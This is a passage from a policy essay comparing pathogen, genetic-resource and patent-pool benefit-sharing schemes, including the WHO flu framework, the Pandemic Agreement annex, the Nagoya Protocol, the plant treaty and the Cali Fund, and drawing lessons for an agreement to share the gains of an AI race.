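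Indonesia's bargaining position was stronger than its legal one because bird flu had hit it hard, flu viruses keep changing, and the WHO could not track the changes there without fresh samples. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six countries, including Indonesia, a total of $18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the main disagreement remained unresolved. The dispute was not settled until May 2011. In the meantime, a different flu strain caused the 2009 pandemic and renewed the quarrel over access to vaccines, according to *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*.

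A country that holds a pathogen can bargain with it only until someone else has it too. When Zika broke out in Brazil in 2016, Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples. Brazil's terms stopped mattering once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect their own samples (*Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*).

### How the PIP Framework works

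The framework relies on two standard material transfer agreements, which are fixed contracts that set what the recipient of a sample owes in return. Samples move through it as follows:

1. A national laboratory sends samples of a flu virus with pandemic potential to the WHO's network of flu laboratories. The first agreement, SMTA 1, covers transfers inside this network. By sending the samples, the country consents to the network passing them on.
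2. The network's laboratories assess the danger and prepare viruses that manufacturers can use to make vaccines.
3. Any company, university or other body outside the network that receives the material must sign the second agreement, SMTA 2, with the WHO.
4. A public online system records each shipment, so the WHO knows who has received material and ought to have signed.

Under the WHO's 2011 model contract, vaccine and antiviral manufacturers choose at least two of six commitments. They can donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, with the percentage negotiable between 5% and 20%. They can donate or reserve courses of antiviral drugs. They can also license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries, for a fair royalty or for free. A company can therefore meet its obligations without donating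 any doses, for instance by reserving some at affordable prices and granting licences for a royalty.

Other recipients owe less, as WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* shows:

| Who receives the virus | What they must promise | Agreements listed |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and antiviral manufacturers | At least two options from a list of six | 15 |
| Makers of test kits and other pandemic products | One option, such as donated kits or training | 2 |
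| Universities, research institutes and others | Nothing, though the WHO asks them to consider contributing | 76, of which 29 offered something |

The best feature of these contracts is that they promise the WHO a share of production in "real time", so it does not have to wait for a manufacturer to fill earlier orders. If a factory has promised 10% and makes a million doses in its first week, the WHO should get 100,000 of them.

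By late 2025 the WHO had secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 test kits, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The vaccine figure is a percentage because nobody knows how many doses manufacturers will make. If they made 4 billion in a year, 11% would be 440 million.

Companies that use the laboratory network also pay an annual partnership contribution. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) set the total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. Together, the companies therefore owe $28 million a year, and each company's share depends on its nature and capacity. The money pays for preparing countries, responding to a pandemic and running the framework's secretariat (WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*). Until 2017, the WHO reserved 30% of the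 money for pandemic response (WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*).

Since payments began in 2012, the WHO has collected $350 million, or about $25 million a year. It has used the money to support laboratories, regulators and pandemic planning in 86 countries. The head of the PIP Framework's secretariat calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health (Huvos, 2026, *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*).

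### What no pandemic has tested

There has been no flu pandemic since the framework began, and the framework did not cover COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus. So no manufacturer has yet had to hand over a tenth of its vaccine while its own government was demanding every dose. The annual payments are good evidence that companies will pay a modest, predictable sum for access to something they use every year, but they do not show whether companies would keep the larger promise to supply vaccine during a pandemic.

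In 2011 WHO members planned a stockpile that would start with 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, a third to contain the first outbreaks and the rest for developing countries. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* calls what the contracts provide a "virtual" stockpile, because the vaccine would not exist until a pandemic began.

The contracts bind companies but not the governments of the countries where their factories are. The framework itself is soft law, so it does not legally bind states (*A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response*). Governments agreed only that they "should urge" manufacturers to set vaccine aside for developing countries. If a government banned exports, a company could fail to deliver through no fault of its own. The model contract sends disputes to binding arbitration, but leaves the parties to negotiate liability, termination and force majeure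 (the events that excuse a failure to perform). Even if the WHO won its case, the award might come long after the vaccine was needed.

Genetic data are another weak point. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that the framework's definition of biological materials leaves out genetic sequences, so they are not handled the same way as samples. A company that can make its vaccine from a published sequence may never need a sample, so it may never have to sign. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts that the WHO has had as much bargaining power over companies as the framework's negotiators expected.

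### How the COVID-19 promises fared

In 2020 the WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX, which bought COVID-19 vaccines on behalf of many countries and aimed to share them fairly. Its target was to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it delivered less than half of that on time and reached its billionth dose in mid-January 2022.

Richer countries had ordered COVID-19 vaccines first. By mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a vaccine, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries, which have about a seventh of the world's people. On 18 January 2021, the WHO's director-general said that at least 49 richer countries had together given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given 25 doses. According to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending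 Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*, developing countries could not at first get vaccines even for their health workers.

Export limits then cut off much of what COVAX had managed to buy. Its main early supplier was the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports, and COVAX warned that up to 90 million doses due in March and April would be late. The Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Richer countries did the same on a smaller scale. In March 2021, Italy used a new European Union rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia.

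Supply eventually recovered, but in December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses from COVAX, mainly because the doses were close to expiring. COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories when it closed at the end of 2023. That was about as many as it had promised, but two years late.

A real-time share would have helped. A tenth of the vaccine behind those first 39 million injections would have been about 4 million doses, enough to protect many health workers. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses in 2021, and a fifth of that would have exceeded COVAX's target. But a percentage in a contract would not have got vaccine out of India in April. The Indian government would also have had to promise in advance not to block the WHO's share, and then keep that promise during a wave of deaths.

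For an AI agreement, late delivery could be as bad as none. A vaccine that comes two years late still protects people, but if transformative AI gives the winner a lasting advantage, a share of the benefits that comes two years late may do nothing to reassure the loser. In Bova and colleagues' race model, even doubt about payment makes the race more dangerous.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

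The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025. Article 12 extends the exchange of samples for benefits beyond flu to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests for the disease, as it makes them. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the manufacturer's size and type. This is stricter than the PIP Framework, which lets a company choose commitments that involve no donation.

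The percentages apply only in a declared pandemic emergency. In an ordinary public health emergency of international concern, a lower level of alarm, Article 12 mentions only "options" for access. The obligations also cover only "participating" companies, so a company that signs no contract owes nothing.

Negotiators agreed on these principles but left the working rules to a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) explains that under Article 33 no country can sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Requiring the annex first protects developing countries from committing to share pathogens before they know what they will get in return. It also delays the rest of the agreement, including measures on prevention and supply chains,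 until the annex is settled.

The annex was due in May 2026, but on 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). Three weeks later the Assembly gave them another year. It also told them to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", according to a report for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation (Buder, 2026). This instruction makes purely voluntary benefits less likely but leaves open what the contracts will require.

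### Two models and a dispute over contracts

In July 2026 the African countries and the European Union each proposed a way to run the system (Cullinan, *Pandemic Talks*, 2026).

Under Africa's "federated" model, countries or regional centres keep their samples and data. A user registers once with a central catalogue, which sends each request to whichever centre holds the data. The user accepts that centre's terms, the analysis runs there, and only the results leave the centre. Before getting access, a manufacturer must also sign a contract with the WHO to donate 10% of any resulting products and supply another 10% at cost. Critics say this could slow research, but the proposal cites a similar European system that answers queries across 22 countries in about 5 to 30 minutes.

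The EU's "hybrid" model would build on the many places where scientists already share data, some of which do not require users to register. It would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Users would have legally binding obligations that vary by type of user and by whether there is an emergency.

Both models include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, contracts, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to its genetic data. They differ mainly over who controls the data and when a user's obligations begin. Under Africa's model, the holder can refuse the next request, much as a developer can when its AI model stays on its own computers. The EU's model is closer to releasing the weights and relying on a licence.

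The hardest dispute is over the contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted drafts that would tie access to enforceable obligations from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that this could slow research, burden small companies and drive users to sources outside the system. A draft from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) defines a participating manufacturer as one that has "willingly" signed with the WHO. The drug companies' federation, IFPMA, also wants to keep data open, and warned of a "clear shift away from open access systems" (*Statement on PABS Instrument*, 2026).

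Developing countries reply that such a system would bind them but not companies. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that the annex cannot require states to share while letting users opt in, because Article 12 puts sharing and benefits on an equal footing. At the May Assembly, Nigeria said that licences and technology transfer must be obligations, "not options they select from a menu". The PIP Framework offers companies such a menu. That flexibility probably helped the WHO sign up large manufacturers, but it also let them choose the options that cost them least.

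Countries also disagree about emergencies smaller than a pandemic. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that might cause one, without promising to provide products if it happens, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. A developing-country delegate told the network that developing countries would accept no duty to share without access contracts and early benefits. The September talks nonetheless made some progress on what a country should do when it detects a dangerous pathogen. It would assess the risk, notify the WHO, make samples and data available through authorised bodies and attach identifiers. Whether these steps become compulsory depends on the benefits countries agree to.

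When that round opened, almost every regional group called for binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Another round in November ended without a final text. Governments promised to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). They may well miss this deadline too, since they have already missed one and the contracts were still in dispute when the November talks began.

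Drafters of an AI agreement could easily repeat this sequence, with countries agreeing to fair sharing in principle and leaving the percentages and contracts for later. The Pandemic Agreement set its percentages first, but its negotiators still got stuck over who owed them and when. AI negotiators would have less time, because the gap between leader and follower could change a great deal during a two-year delay.

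### Enforcing the promise when products are sold

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American group that campaigns on access to medicines, disagrees with both sides about the point at which sharing should be enforced. Its briefing for the September talks, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), proposes that governments enforce it when a company registers or sells a product. To sell a pandemic vaccine in a member country, a company would have to show a binding agreement with the WHO, whether or not it had ever used a shared sample.

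Love gives three reasons. Companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere, as they could with COVID-19 once it had spread. Contracts that follow data from user to user make it harder for scientists to combine data quickly. And when a company trains an AI model on millions of sequences, nobody can show that one country's sequence led to a particular drug. Even a company that can avoid a database has no substitute for the American or European market.

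At the November talks, Pakistan responded to the claim that companies can get pathogens elsewhere by saying that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Algeria, speaking for the African countries, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience". Developing countries also have a practical reason for caution, because if they gave up control over access, they would depend on rich countries to enforce the rule against those countries' own drug companies.

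Love argues more convincingly about leverage than about trust. The proposal does not rule out access contracts, so the annex could include both. Its weakness is that the rule would apply to products for a particular emergency, so a health ministry might have to refuse a life-saving vaccine during a pandemic because the manufacturer had not signed. Few ministers would do that, and manufacturers know it. Love admits that governments could ignore the rule and that some put national security first during COVID-19. The rule would be more believable if companies had to sign beforehand, perhaps as a condition of selling their ordinary vaccines.

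AI suits this kind of enforcement better in one respect. Developers sell access all the time, so a government could require a benefit-sharing contract years before any breakthrough, and it could refuse a chatbot far more easily than a vaccine. The government would not need to know whose data went into the model. But the rule would not cover a laboratory that kept its best model for its own research, and it would be hard to apply to weights that anyone can download.

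### What states outside the AI frontier could withhold

Indonesia could bargain because it had something that other countries needed and could not get elsewhere. Most states without a frontier AI developer have nothing comparable. What they do have is unevenly spread:

| Resource | Who could withhold it | Why the threat is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost any country | Developers have already copied most of what is public |
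| Chipmaking | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | They rely on American protection, technology or customers |
| Minerals | Producers such as Chile and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Chips need small amounts, and AI companies rarely buy them directly |
| Energy | Gulf states and others with cheap power | Developers can build data centres elsewhere |
| Markets | The European Union, India, Brazil | Companies can leave smaller markets, and Washington can retaliate |

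Data are the closest equivalent to pathogen samples, but they give a country much less bargaining power. A developer that has copied a country's websites can keep using them, whereas a flu sample becomes less useful when a new strain appears. A country could still charge for hospital records and recordings of less common languages, which are harder to copy, but these matter more for medical tools and local services than for the race to build frontier AI.

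The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines have the most leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. In principle, their governments could restrict sales to countries that had joined a sharing agreement. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and the Netherlands has generally gone along with American controls on sales to China. Both governments are more likely to use their position to get good terms for themselves than to win benefits for Africa.

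Indonesia has also used minerals in this way. In 2020 it banned exports of raw nickel ore, and foreign companies built smelters there to keep their supply. But nickel goes mostly into steel and batteries, and some minerals that matter more for chips, such as gallium, come mainly from China, which is already in the race. Countries with energy can sell it, but they have little leverage from threatening to withhold it. Gulf states can offer cheap power, land and capital, and Qatar has secured American chips, but if one refused to host a data centre, the developer could go to a neighbour.

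Markets are the most promising source of leverage, because they do not depend on owning anything rare. Suppose a group of countries provides 10% of a developer's profits and demands a share of its worldwide profits in return for market access. The developer would rather leave than pay more than 10%, though it might pay somewhat more if leaving would hand those customers to a rival, which is a real worry in a race. That is still far below the share the winner would have to give up in the earlier example from Bova and colleagues' model, which was 42% if it went to a rival or 79% if it went to a shared cause. Countries outside the frontier could win useful benefits for themselves this way, but they could not force the winner to give up enough to remove the reason to race.

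They may struggle to get even that. Canada planned a 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue but dropped it in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. If a rich country of 40 million people could not keep a 3% tax, a poorer one acting alone would have little chance of winning a larger demand. A group that included the European Union and India would be much harder to intimidate, and smaller countries would probably gain more by adopting its rules than by making threats of their own.

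## Setting a payment rate and collecting it under the genetic resource treaties

Since the 1990s, most countries have agreed that companies which profit from another country's plants, microbes or genes should share the benefits. The treaties that set a payment rate use around 1% or less, and even so they have collected very little. Such rates are far too low to slow an AI race, but the treaties show how companies avoid paying and which terms make that harder.

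### Separate deals or a common contract

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the 1992 treaty that Indonesia invoked over its flu viruses, lets each country set the terms of access to its genetic resources. A drug company that wants a soil fungus from Kenya, for example, needs Kenya's consent and a contract with it. In return, the company might promise a royalty, laboratory equipment or training for local scientists. This design is bilateral because each user negotiates separately with each country whose material it wants.

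Kenya could do little if the company took the fungus home and ignored the contract. In 2010 the CBD's members therefore adopted the Nagoya Protocol, which gives the company's own government a part in the checking. The main steps, some of which the *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources and Benefit Sharing Fact Sheet* (2022) sets out, are these:

1. The company gets consent from Kenya's national authority and agrees on what it will give back.
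2. The authority issues a permit and publishes it in an online register, the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House. The published permit then serves as an internationally recognised certificate of compliance.
3. The company's home country designates checkpoints at one or more stages between research and sale. A checkpoint might be a research funder, a patent office or a drug regulator, and it asks where the company got its material.
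4. The checkpoint reports the answers to the clearing-house, so that Kenya can compare them with the permit.

Bilateral deals work less well for crops than for a single valuable fungus, because a breeder may cross wheat from a dozen countries to produce one variety, and nobody could say how much of its value came from each. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture of 2001, usually called the plant treaty, therefore has a multilateral system for wheat, rice and dozens of other crops. Breeders take samples from participating seed banks under one standard material transfer agreement, the kind of fixed contract that the WHO later used for flu viruses. Any payments go into a common fund that supports farmers and conservation in developing countries, whichever country the seed came from.

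General-purpose AI is more like wheat than like the fungus because developers train their models on text from almost every country. Separate contracts with each country would be impractical, so an agreement would need common terms and a common fund.

### What a seed company owes

Under the plant treaty's standard contract, which dates from 2006, a company must pay if it sells a variety bred from treaty material and prevents others from using that variety for research and breeding, usually with a patent. The rate is 1.1% of sales after a 30% deduction, which comes to 0.77% of total sales. The company can instead choose to pay 0.5% of all its sales of that crop, with or without a patent.

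Suppose a company sells $40 million of wheat seed a year, of which $10 million comes from one new variety bred from treaty material.

| The company's choice | Calculation | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patent the variety and pay the standard rate | 0.77% of $10 million | $77,000 |
| Pay the crop-wide rate | 0.5% of $40 million | $200,000 |
| Leave the variety open to other breeders | Voluntary | Nothing required |

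The crop-wide rate is cheaper only if patented varieties bred from treaty material make up more than about 65% of the company's sales of that crop. Many companies can avoid both rates. Plant breeders' rights, the usual protection for new varieties in Europe, stop competitors from selling a variety but let them breed from it, so a company that relies on these rights rather than patents owes nothing. A company can also breed from its own collection and never sign the contract.

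A new variety can take ten years or more to develop, so the treaty's members could not expect money at once. But no company made a substantial payment until 2018, when the vegetable seed company Nunhems paid about $119,000. By then governments had given the fund more than a hundred times as much, so a system designed to collect money from users was mainly distributing government aid.

The treaty's members began negotiating a remedy in 2013. Their main idea was a subscription, under which a company would pay a small percentage of all its seed sales in return for access to everything in the system. This would remove the need to prove which seed went into which variety. They were still negotiating it 12 years later, when the treaty's governing body met in Lima in November 2025. If an AI agreement's first payment formula failed, its members would have to replace it faster than this.

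### Permits that few people check

Governments have published thousands of certificates under the Nagoya Protocol. A certificate proves that a government gave permission, but not that the user later paid anything. Checkpoint reports could help show whether users paid, but governments have published far fewer of them.

Countries reviewed the protocol in Nairobi in August 2026, almost 12 years after it entered into force, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) describes the discussion. Several countries, including Peru, South Africa and Uganda, urged others to set up their checkpoints and get them fully working. Brazil and India wanted a weaker text that called only for "progressive operationalization", and the meeting approved a version of their amendments. Fiji said Pacific countries were finding it hard to run checkpoints at all.

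Few cases have reached the protocol's compliance committee. South Africa and Namibia pointed out that this does not prove countries are complying, and Malawi wanted to find out whether governments even knew how to use the procedure. They were right to be suspicious, because a committee would also receive few complaints if nobody was checking for violations.

Businesses complain that the rules are too complicated. In Nairobi the International Chamber of Commerce, with support from Britain and Japan, asked for clearer national laws. In one case, Brazil's law delayed foreign work on the Zika virus. But it is hard to tell whether such rules have deterred much research, because nobody records the projects that scientists decide not to start.

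In a 2024 report for the British government, the consultancy ICF compared three compulsory charges on companies that use genetic data: a percentage levy, a flat fee and a subscription. According to *Revealed* (Dwyer 2025), which is based on documents released under Britain's freedom of information law, ICF expected all three to harm innovation to some extent and a levy on profits to harm it least. This was a forecast, but the reasoning is plausible. A scientist who spends six months getting a permit to use a fungus loses that time even if the fungus turns out to be useless, whereas a levy on profits isn't due until something has succeeded.

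### How digital data got round the rules

All these controls depend on somebody handing over a physical sample. Digital sequence information is a record of the order of the units in DNA, RNA or a protein. Scientists routinely put these records in public databases, and a company that finds a useful gene there can have it made in a laboratory without asking the country where the organism lives.

A country can deny a company access to a plant, but not to a genetic sequence that is already public (Makowska-Curran, 2026, *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*). Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their laws to cover sequence data from their territory, but enforcement remains weak because the international databases that hold the data do not apply those laws.

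Sequence data also make it hard to prove use, as Love pointed out about pathogens. Even an honest company might not know which of thousands of sequences had helped. The plant treaty's contract has the same gap. It charges for varieties that contain treaty material, but a breeder who works from published data may never have received any.

AI developers could deny use even more easily. A language model doesn't contain an identifiable piece of each website in its training data, and only the developer knows exactly what those data were. An agreement that required payment only after proof that a model was trained on a country's data would probably collect as little as the plant treaty has.

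### The Cali Fund

In November 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, the CBD's members tried to solve this problem by dropping the link to particular sequences. They created the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Companies in seven sectors that use sequence data directly or indirectly, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue each year. The rates apply to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profits. Universities and public databases are not expected to pay, according to Planet Tracker's *Could corporates end up paying USD 2bn for genetic data?*

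A company that can choose between the two rates will choose the cheaper one, which is the profit rate if its profits are below 10% of revenue and the revenue rate if they are higher. AstraZeneca, for example, had revenue of £41 billion and pre-tax profit of £6.6 billion in 2024, so it could pay £41 million at the revenue rate instead of £66 million at the profit rate. A company with no profits could choose the profit rate and owe nothing. This would be a serious flaw in an AI agreement, because a developer can have large sales and still make a loss by spending even more on computing power.

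Makowska-Curran estimates that 21,690 companies in 100 countries meet the criteria and would pay a total of $3.6 billion a year if all took part. The estimate leaves out the United States, which has never joined the CBD. At the level of voluntary participation Makowska-Curran considers realistic, the total falls to $929 million. Information and AI companies would contribute about $900 million of the full amount, or about a quarter, but only about $100 million of the voluntary amount, or 11%. Pharmaceutical companies would provide half of the voluntary total.

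Contributions have so far fallen far short of even the lower estimate. Dwyer found that the fund was still empty five months after it opened. The first donation was $1,000, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund* reported that the main users of sequence data were still largely ignoring the fund after a year, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) described it as "nearly empty" in October 2026. Makowska-Curran warns that voluntary schemes start slowly and gain members as joining becomes more respectable. But a fund that needs many years to attract members would be of little use in an AI race.

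Much of this is because the final Cali decision states only that companies "should" pay, whereas earlier drafts used "shall" and "will". The emails that Dwyer obtained show that, before the launch, British officials looked for companies that would be "frontrunners" and set an example. AstraZeneca declined a meeting while it assessed its position. GSK had nobody available and was waiting for more details. The British drug industry's association wrote that companies generally regarded the rates as "unrealistic", and that it could not overstate how important it was for the fund to remain voluntary.

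Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics who studies these agreements, told Dwyer that industry groups caused most of the hesitation because they feared setting a precedent. A company that pays first gives up money its competitors keep, and makes it harder for the whole industry to argue for a lower rate. Companies in an AI race would have a stronger reason to wait, since a rival that didn't pay could spend the money on getting ahead.

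The WHO's flu framework has collected far more than the Cali Fund from some of the same industry, probably because manufacturers must sign a contract before they receive a virus, whereas a company that pays nothing into the Cali Fund can still download every genetic sequence.

### What countries decided in Yerevan

The CBD's members met again at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and had a chance to change the fund's terms. In its *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers whether companies should pay on their total revenue or could choose to count only products that use sequence data. Counting only those products sounds fairer to a company that rarely uses such data, but it would bring back the need to prove use, which the fund's designers had tried to avoid.

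Carbon Brief reports that countries approved all the major texts. The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, leaves most of the hard questions to the next conference, in 2028. It reaffirms the two rates as "indicative", sets up a working group, and calls for a study of payment by product and for countries' views on what "direct and indirect use" means. Companies that pay would get an annual certificate, which might give them some legal protection, but its legal effect has yet to be decided.

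Under the draft, the fund could make grants before 2028 only if it had received $150 million. At the lower of the two rates, AstraZeneca and GSK together could provide that in less than two years. Half of the grants would go to indigenous peoples and local communities. Most of the rest would go to developing countries according to their biodiversity, with smaller parts divided equally or by income.

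The choice of formula strongly affects which countries benefit. Makowska-Curran calculates that if the fund paid countries according to where the sequenced organisms came from, a group made up mainly of rich Western countries would get 48% of the money and African countries 6%. Scientists have sequenced far more material from rich countries. An AI fund that paid countries for their share of the training data would also favor rich countries, because so much of the text online comes from them. It would also pay a rival very little unless the rival's data were important, even though payments to a rival do the most to slow a race.

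### Real rates and the shares in the race models

The treaties' rates are percentages of sales or of profits, while the race models use shares of the whole prize. The table converts the treaties' rates into shares of profit for a company with a 20% profit margin and lists them beside the shares calculated earlier from the models of Tan and of Bova and colleagues.

| Source of the rate | What the winner or company pays | Share of profit or prize |
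|---|---|---|
| Cali Fund | The cheaper of 1% of profit and 0.1% of revenue | 0.5% |
| Plant treaty, crop-wide rate | 0.5% of all sales of the crop | 2.5% |
| Plant treaty, patented variety | 0.77% of that variety's sales | 3.9% |
| Tan's model, mild danger (D = 1) | Payment to the rival | 8% |
| Tan's model, greater danger (D = 10) | Payment to the rival | 33% |
| Bova and colleagues' model | Payment to the rival | 42% |
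| Bova and colleagues' model | Payment to a cause both sides value highly | 79% |

The highest treaty rate is about half the lowest share from the models, and it covers only one product. If the winner of the AI race in Bova and colleagues' example paid its rival 1% of the prize, the chance of a safe outcome would rise only from 25% to 25.3%, so the payment would do almost nothing to slow the race.

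The treaties' low rates suited their negotiators' purpose, which was to raise money for conservation and farming. The negotiators were not trying to make companies indifferent between developing a drug and letting a competitor do it, so it would be unfair to call the treaties failures for not achieving that. However, companies resisted even these low rates and mostly did not pay them, which should worry anyone drafting an AI agreement.

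Governments collect much larger shares in other industries. Norway taxes oil companies' profits from its offshore fields at 78%, almost exactly the highest rate needed in the table, and companies still drill there. Norway can do this because it controls the fields and decides who gets a licence. A government that controls the land, power and permits for data centres has some of the same leverage over AI developers, although they can move elsewhere more easily than companies that depend on a particular oil field.

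But Norway keeps the money it collects, while under an AI agreement the American government might have to collect 42% of American companies' winnings and give it to China. Norway's experience suggests that collecting the money is feasible, but it doesn't solve the political problem of handing it to another country.

### Choosing what makes a company liable

A good trigger for payment is something a company cannot easily hide and would not give up just to avoid paying. Revenue meets this test fairly well, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But a revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research and sells nothing. A computing power threshold would catch that laboratory, since the chips and electricity a large data centre needs are hard to hide. If that threshold were fixed, though, it would miss more developers each year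 as algorithms improved. The safest rule would make a developer liable once it passed either the revenue or the computing threshold.

The developer's parent company should be liable too. A company such as Google can earn money from AI through its search advertising, without selling the AI separately. If only income from AI products counted, the company would have a strong incentive to record that income elsewhere. Charging the whole group would catch some profits that have nothing to do with AI, which is essentially the objection drug companies make to the Cali Fund. For the few companies at the frontier, that unfairness seems a smaller problem than a rule they could escape by relabelling their income.

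Whatever triggers the payment, a share as large as 42% has to apply to profit rather than revenue, because few companies make that much profit on their sales. In a race, this creates the danger that a rival ends up subsidizing a developer's training. A developer that spends another $100 million on training reports $100 million less profit and owes $42 million less, so the rival due to receive the payment in effect covers 42% of the cost. Drafters could prevent this by barring companies from deducting frontier training costs. They could also charge only extremely large profits, as the windfall clause does, though a company close to the threshold would still have a reason to spend more.

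A small compulsory charge on revenue could start straight away. While the sums were still small, governments would learn who pays on time and how companies try to reduce what they owe, though the charge would not slow the race. Governments should require payment by law. The Cali decision only invited them to adopt measures that encourage companies to pay, and let the companies decide whether to do so.

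### A rate that applies until members agree on another

The high seas treaty, in force since January 2026, offers a way to start payments before every detail is settled. It covers genetic material and sequence data from waters that belong to no country. No government can issue permits there, so researchers notify a common clearing-house and the benefits go into a common fund.

Countries have not yet decided what companies will pay. At the Nairobi meeting, Japan objected to a proposal to promote the treaty's benefit-sharing, saying countries were still negotiating how it would work. Until the treaty's members agree on a different arrangement, each developed member must pay the fund an extra 50% of its contribution to the treaty's budget every year. A country that contributes $1 million to the budget owes the fund another $500,000.

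The sums under the high seas treaty are small and come from taxpayers instead of companies, but the rule is clever. Rich countries keep paying while the talks are deadlocked, so they have a reason to help finish them. The Pandemic Agreement lacks this incentive because nobody owes anything while its annex is missing.

An AI agreement could include a default in the same way, at a rate high enough to affect the race. If the default were 40% of extremely large profits, that rate would apply unless the members agreed on another. A government confident of winning might refuse to sign unless it were offered a lower rate or something else it wanted. Persuading it would still be easier while both sides thought they might be the one receiving the money. Once one side was clearly going to win, it would want the lowest rate it could get and could prolong the talks until the race was over.

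## Deciding whether to pool patents and know-how

Rivals can share technology as well as money. In a patent pool, several patent holders license their patents together on common terms, so each can use the others' inventions and outsiders can buy one licence covering all the patents. Some past pools slowed research after they formed, which might appeal to anyone trying to slow an AI race. But the prospect of a pool could make companies race harder to get into it, and a pool limited to patents would leave out most of what gives an AI company its lead.

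### How a patent pool works

In a patent pool, members license their patents to a common administrator, which sells licences to the whole package and divides the royalties. According to *Public Policy toward Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2008), a surprising number of pools divide royalties by patent count, so a company that contributes ten of a hundred patents gets a tenth of the money. This is easy to administer but gives the owner of an unusually valuable patent a reason to stay out. Lucent kept two essential patents out of the pool for MPEG-2, the video compression standard used in DVDs, and later earned far less from licensing than it had expected.

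Many pools also have a grant-back rule, which requires members to share with the pool any future patents essential to the technology. The rule stops members from hiding an invention and later demanding a high price for it. But it also gives them less reason to invent, since they will have to share the results.

Whether a patent pool helps customers depends on whether they need all the patents or can choose among them. Suppose a device needs two patents with different owners. If the licences were free, 100 firms would make the device, and each dollar added to the combined price would reduce that number by one. If the owners set their fees separately, each will charge about $33, and 33 firms will pay the combined $67. If they pool the patents, they will charge $50 for both, and 50 firms will pay. Customers pay less and the owners earn more because the pool takes into account the sales that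 each owner loses when the other raises its fee. Lerner and Tirole compare separate fees to tolls charged by several landowners along a river.

These two patents are complements because neither is useful alone. If either were enough on its own, they would be substitutes, and competition between the owners would push the fee towards zero. A pool would then raise the fee to $50, so it would just be a way to fix prices.

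Regulators often cannot tell whether a pool's patents are substitutes or complements, so Lerner and Tirole favour letting every member also license its patents separately. If the patents are substitutes, a member that gets half of each $50 fee could earn more by selling its own licence for $49, and this competition would force the high price down. Separate licensing would do no harm in a pool of complements, because nobody would want one patent alone. They acknowledge that separate licensing is a less reliable test when customers want different combinations of patents.

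### Sewing machines and aircraft

By the early 1850s, American sewing machine makers were suing one another because nobody could build a good machine without infringing someone else's patent. In 1856 the inventor Elias Howe and three manufacturers, including Singer, formed the first American patent pool and charged other makers $15 a machine. The pool reduced the cost of licensing the nine patents that an up-to-date machine required.

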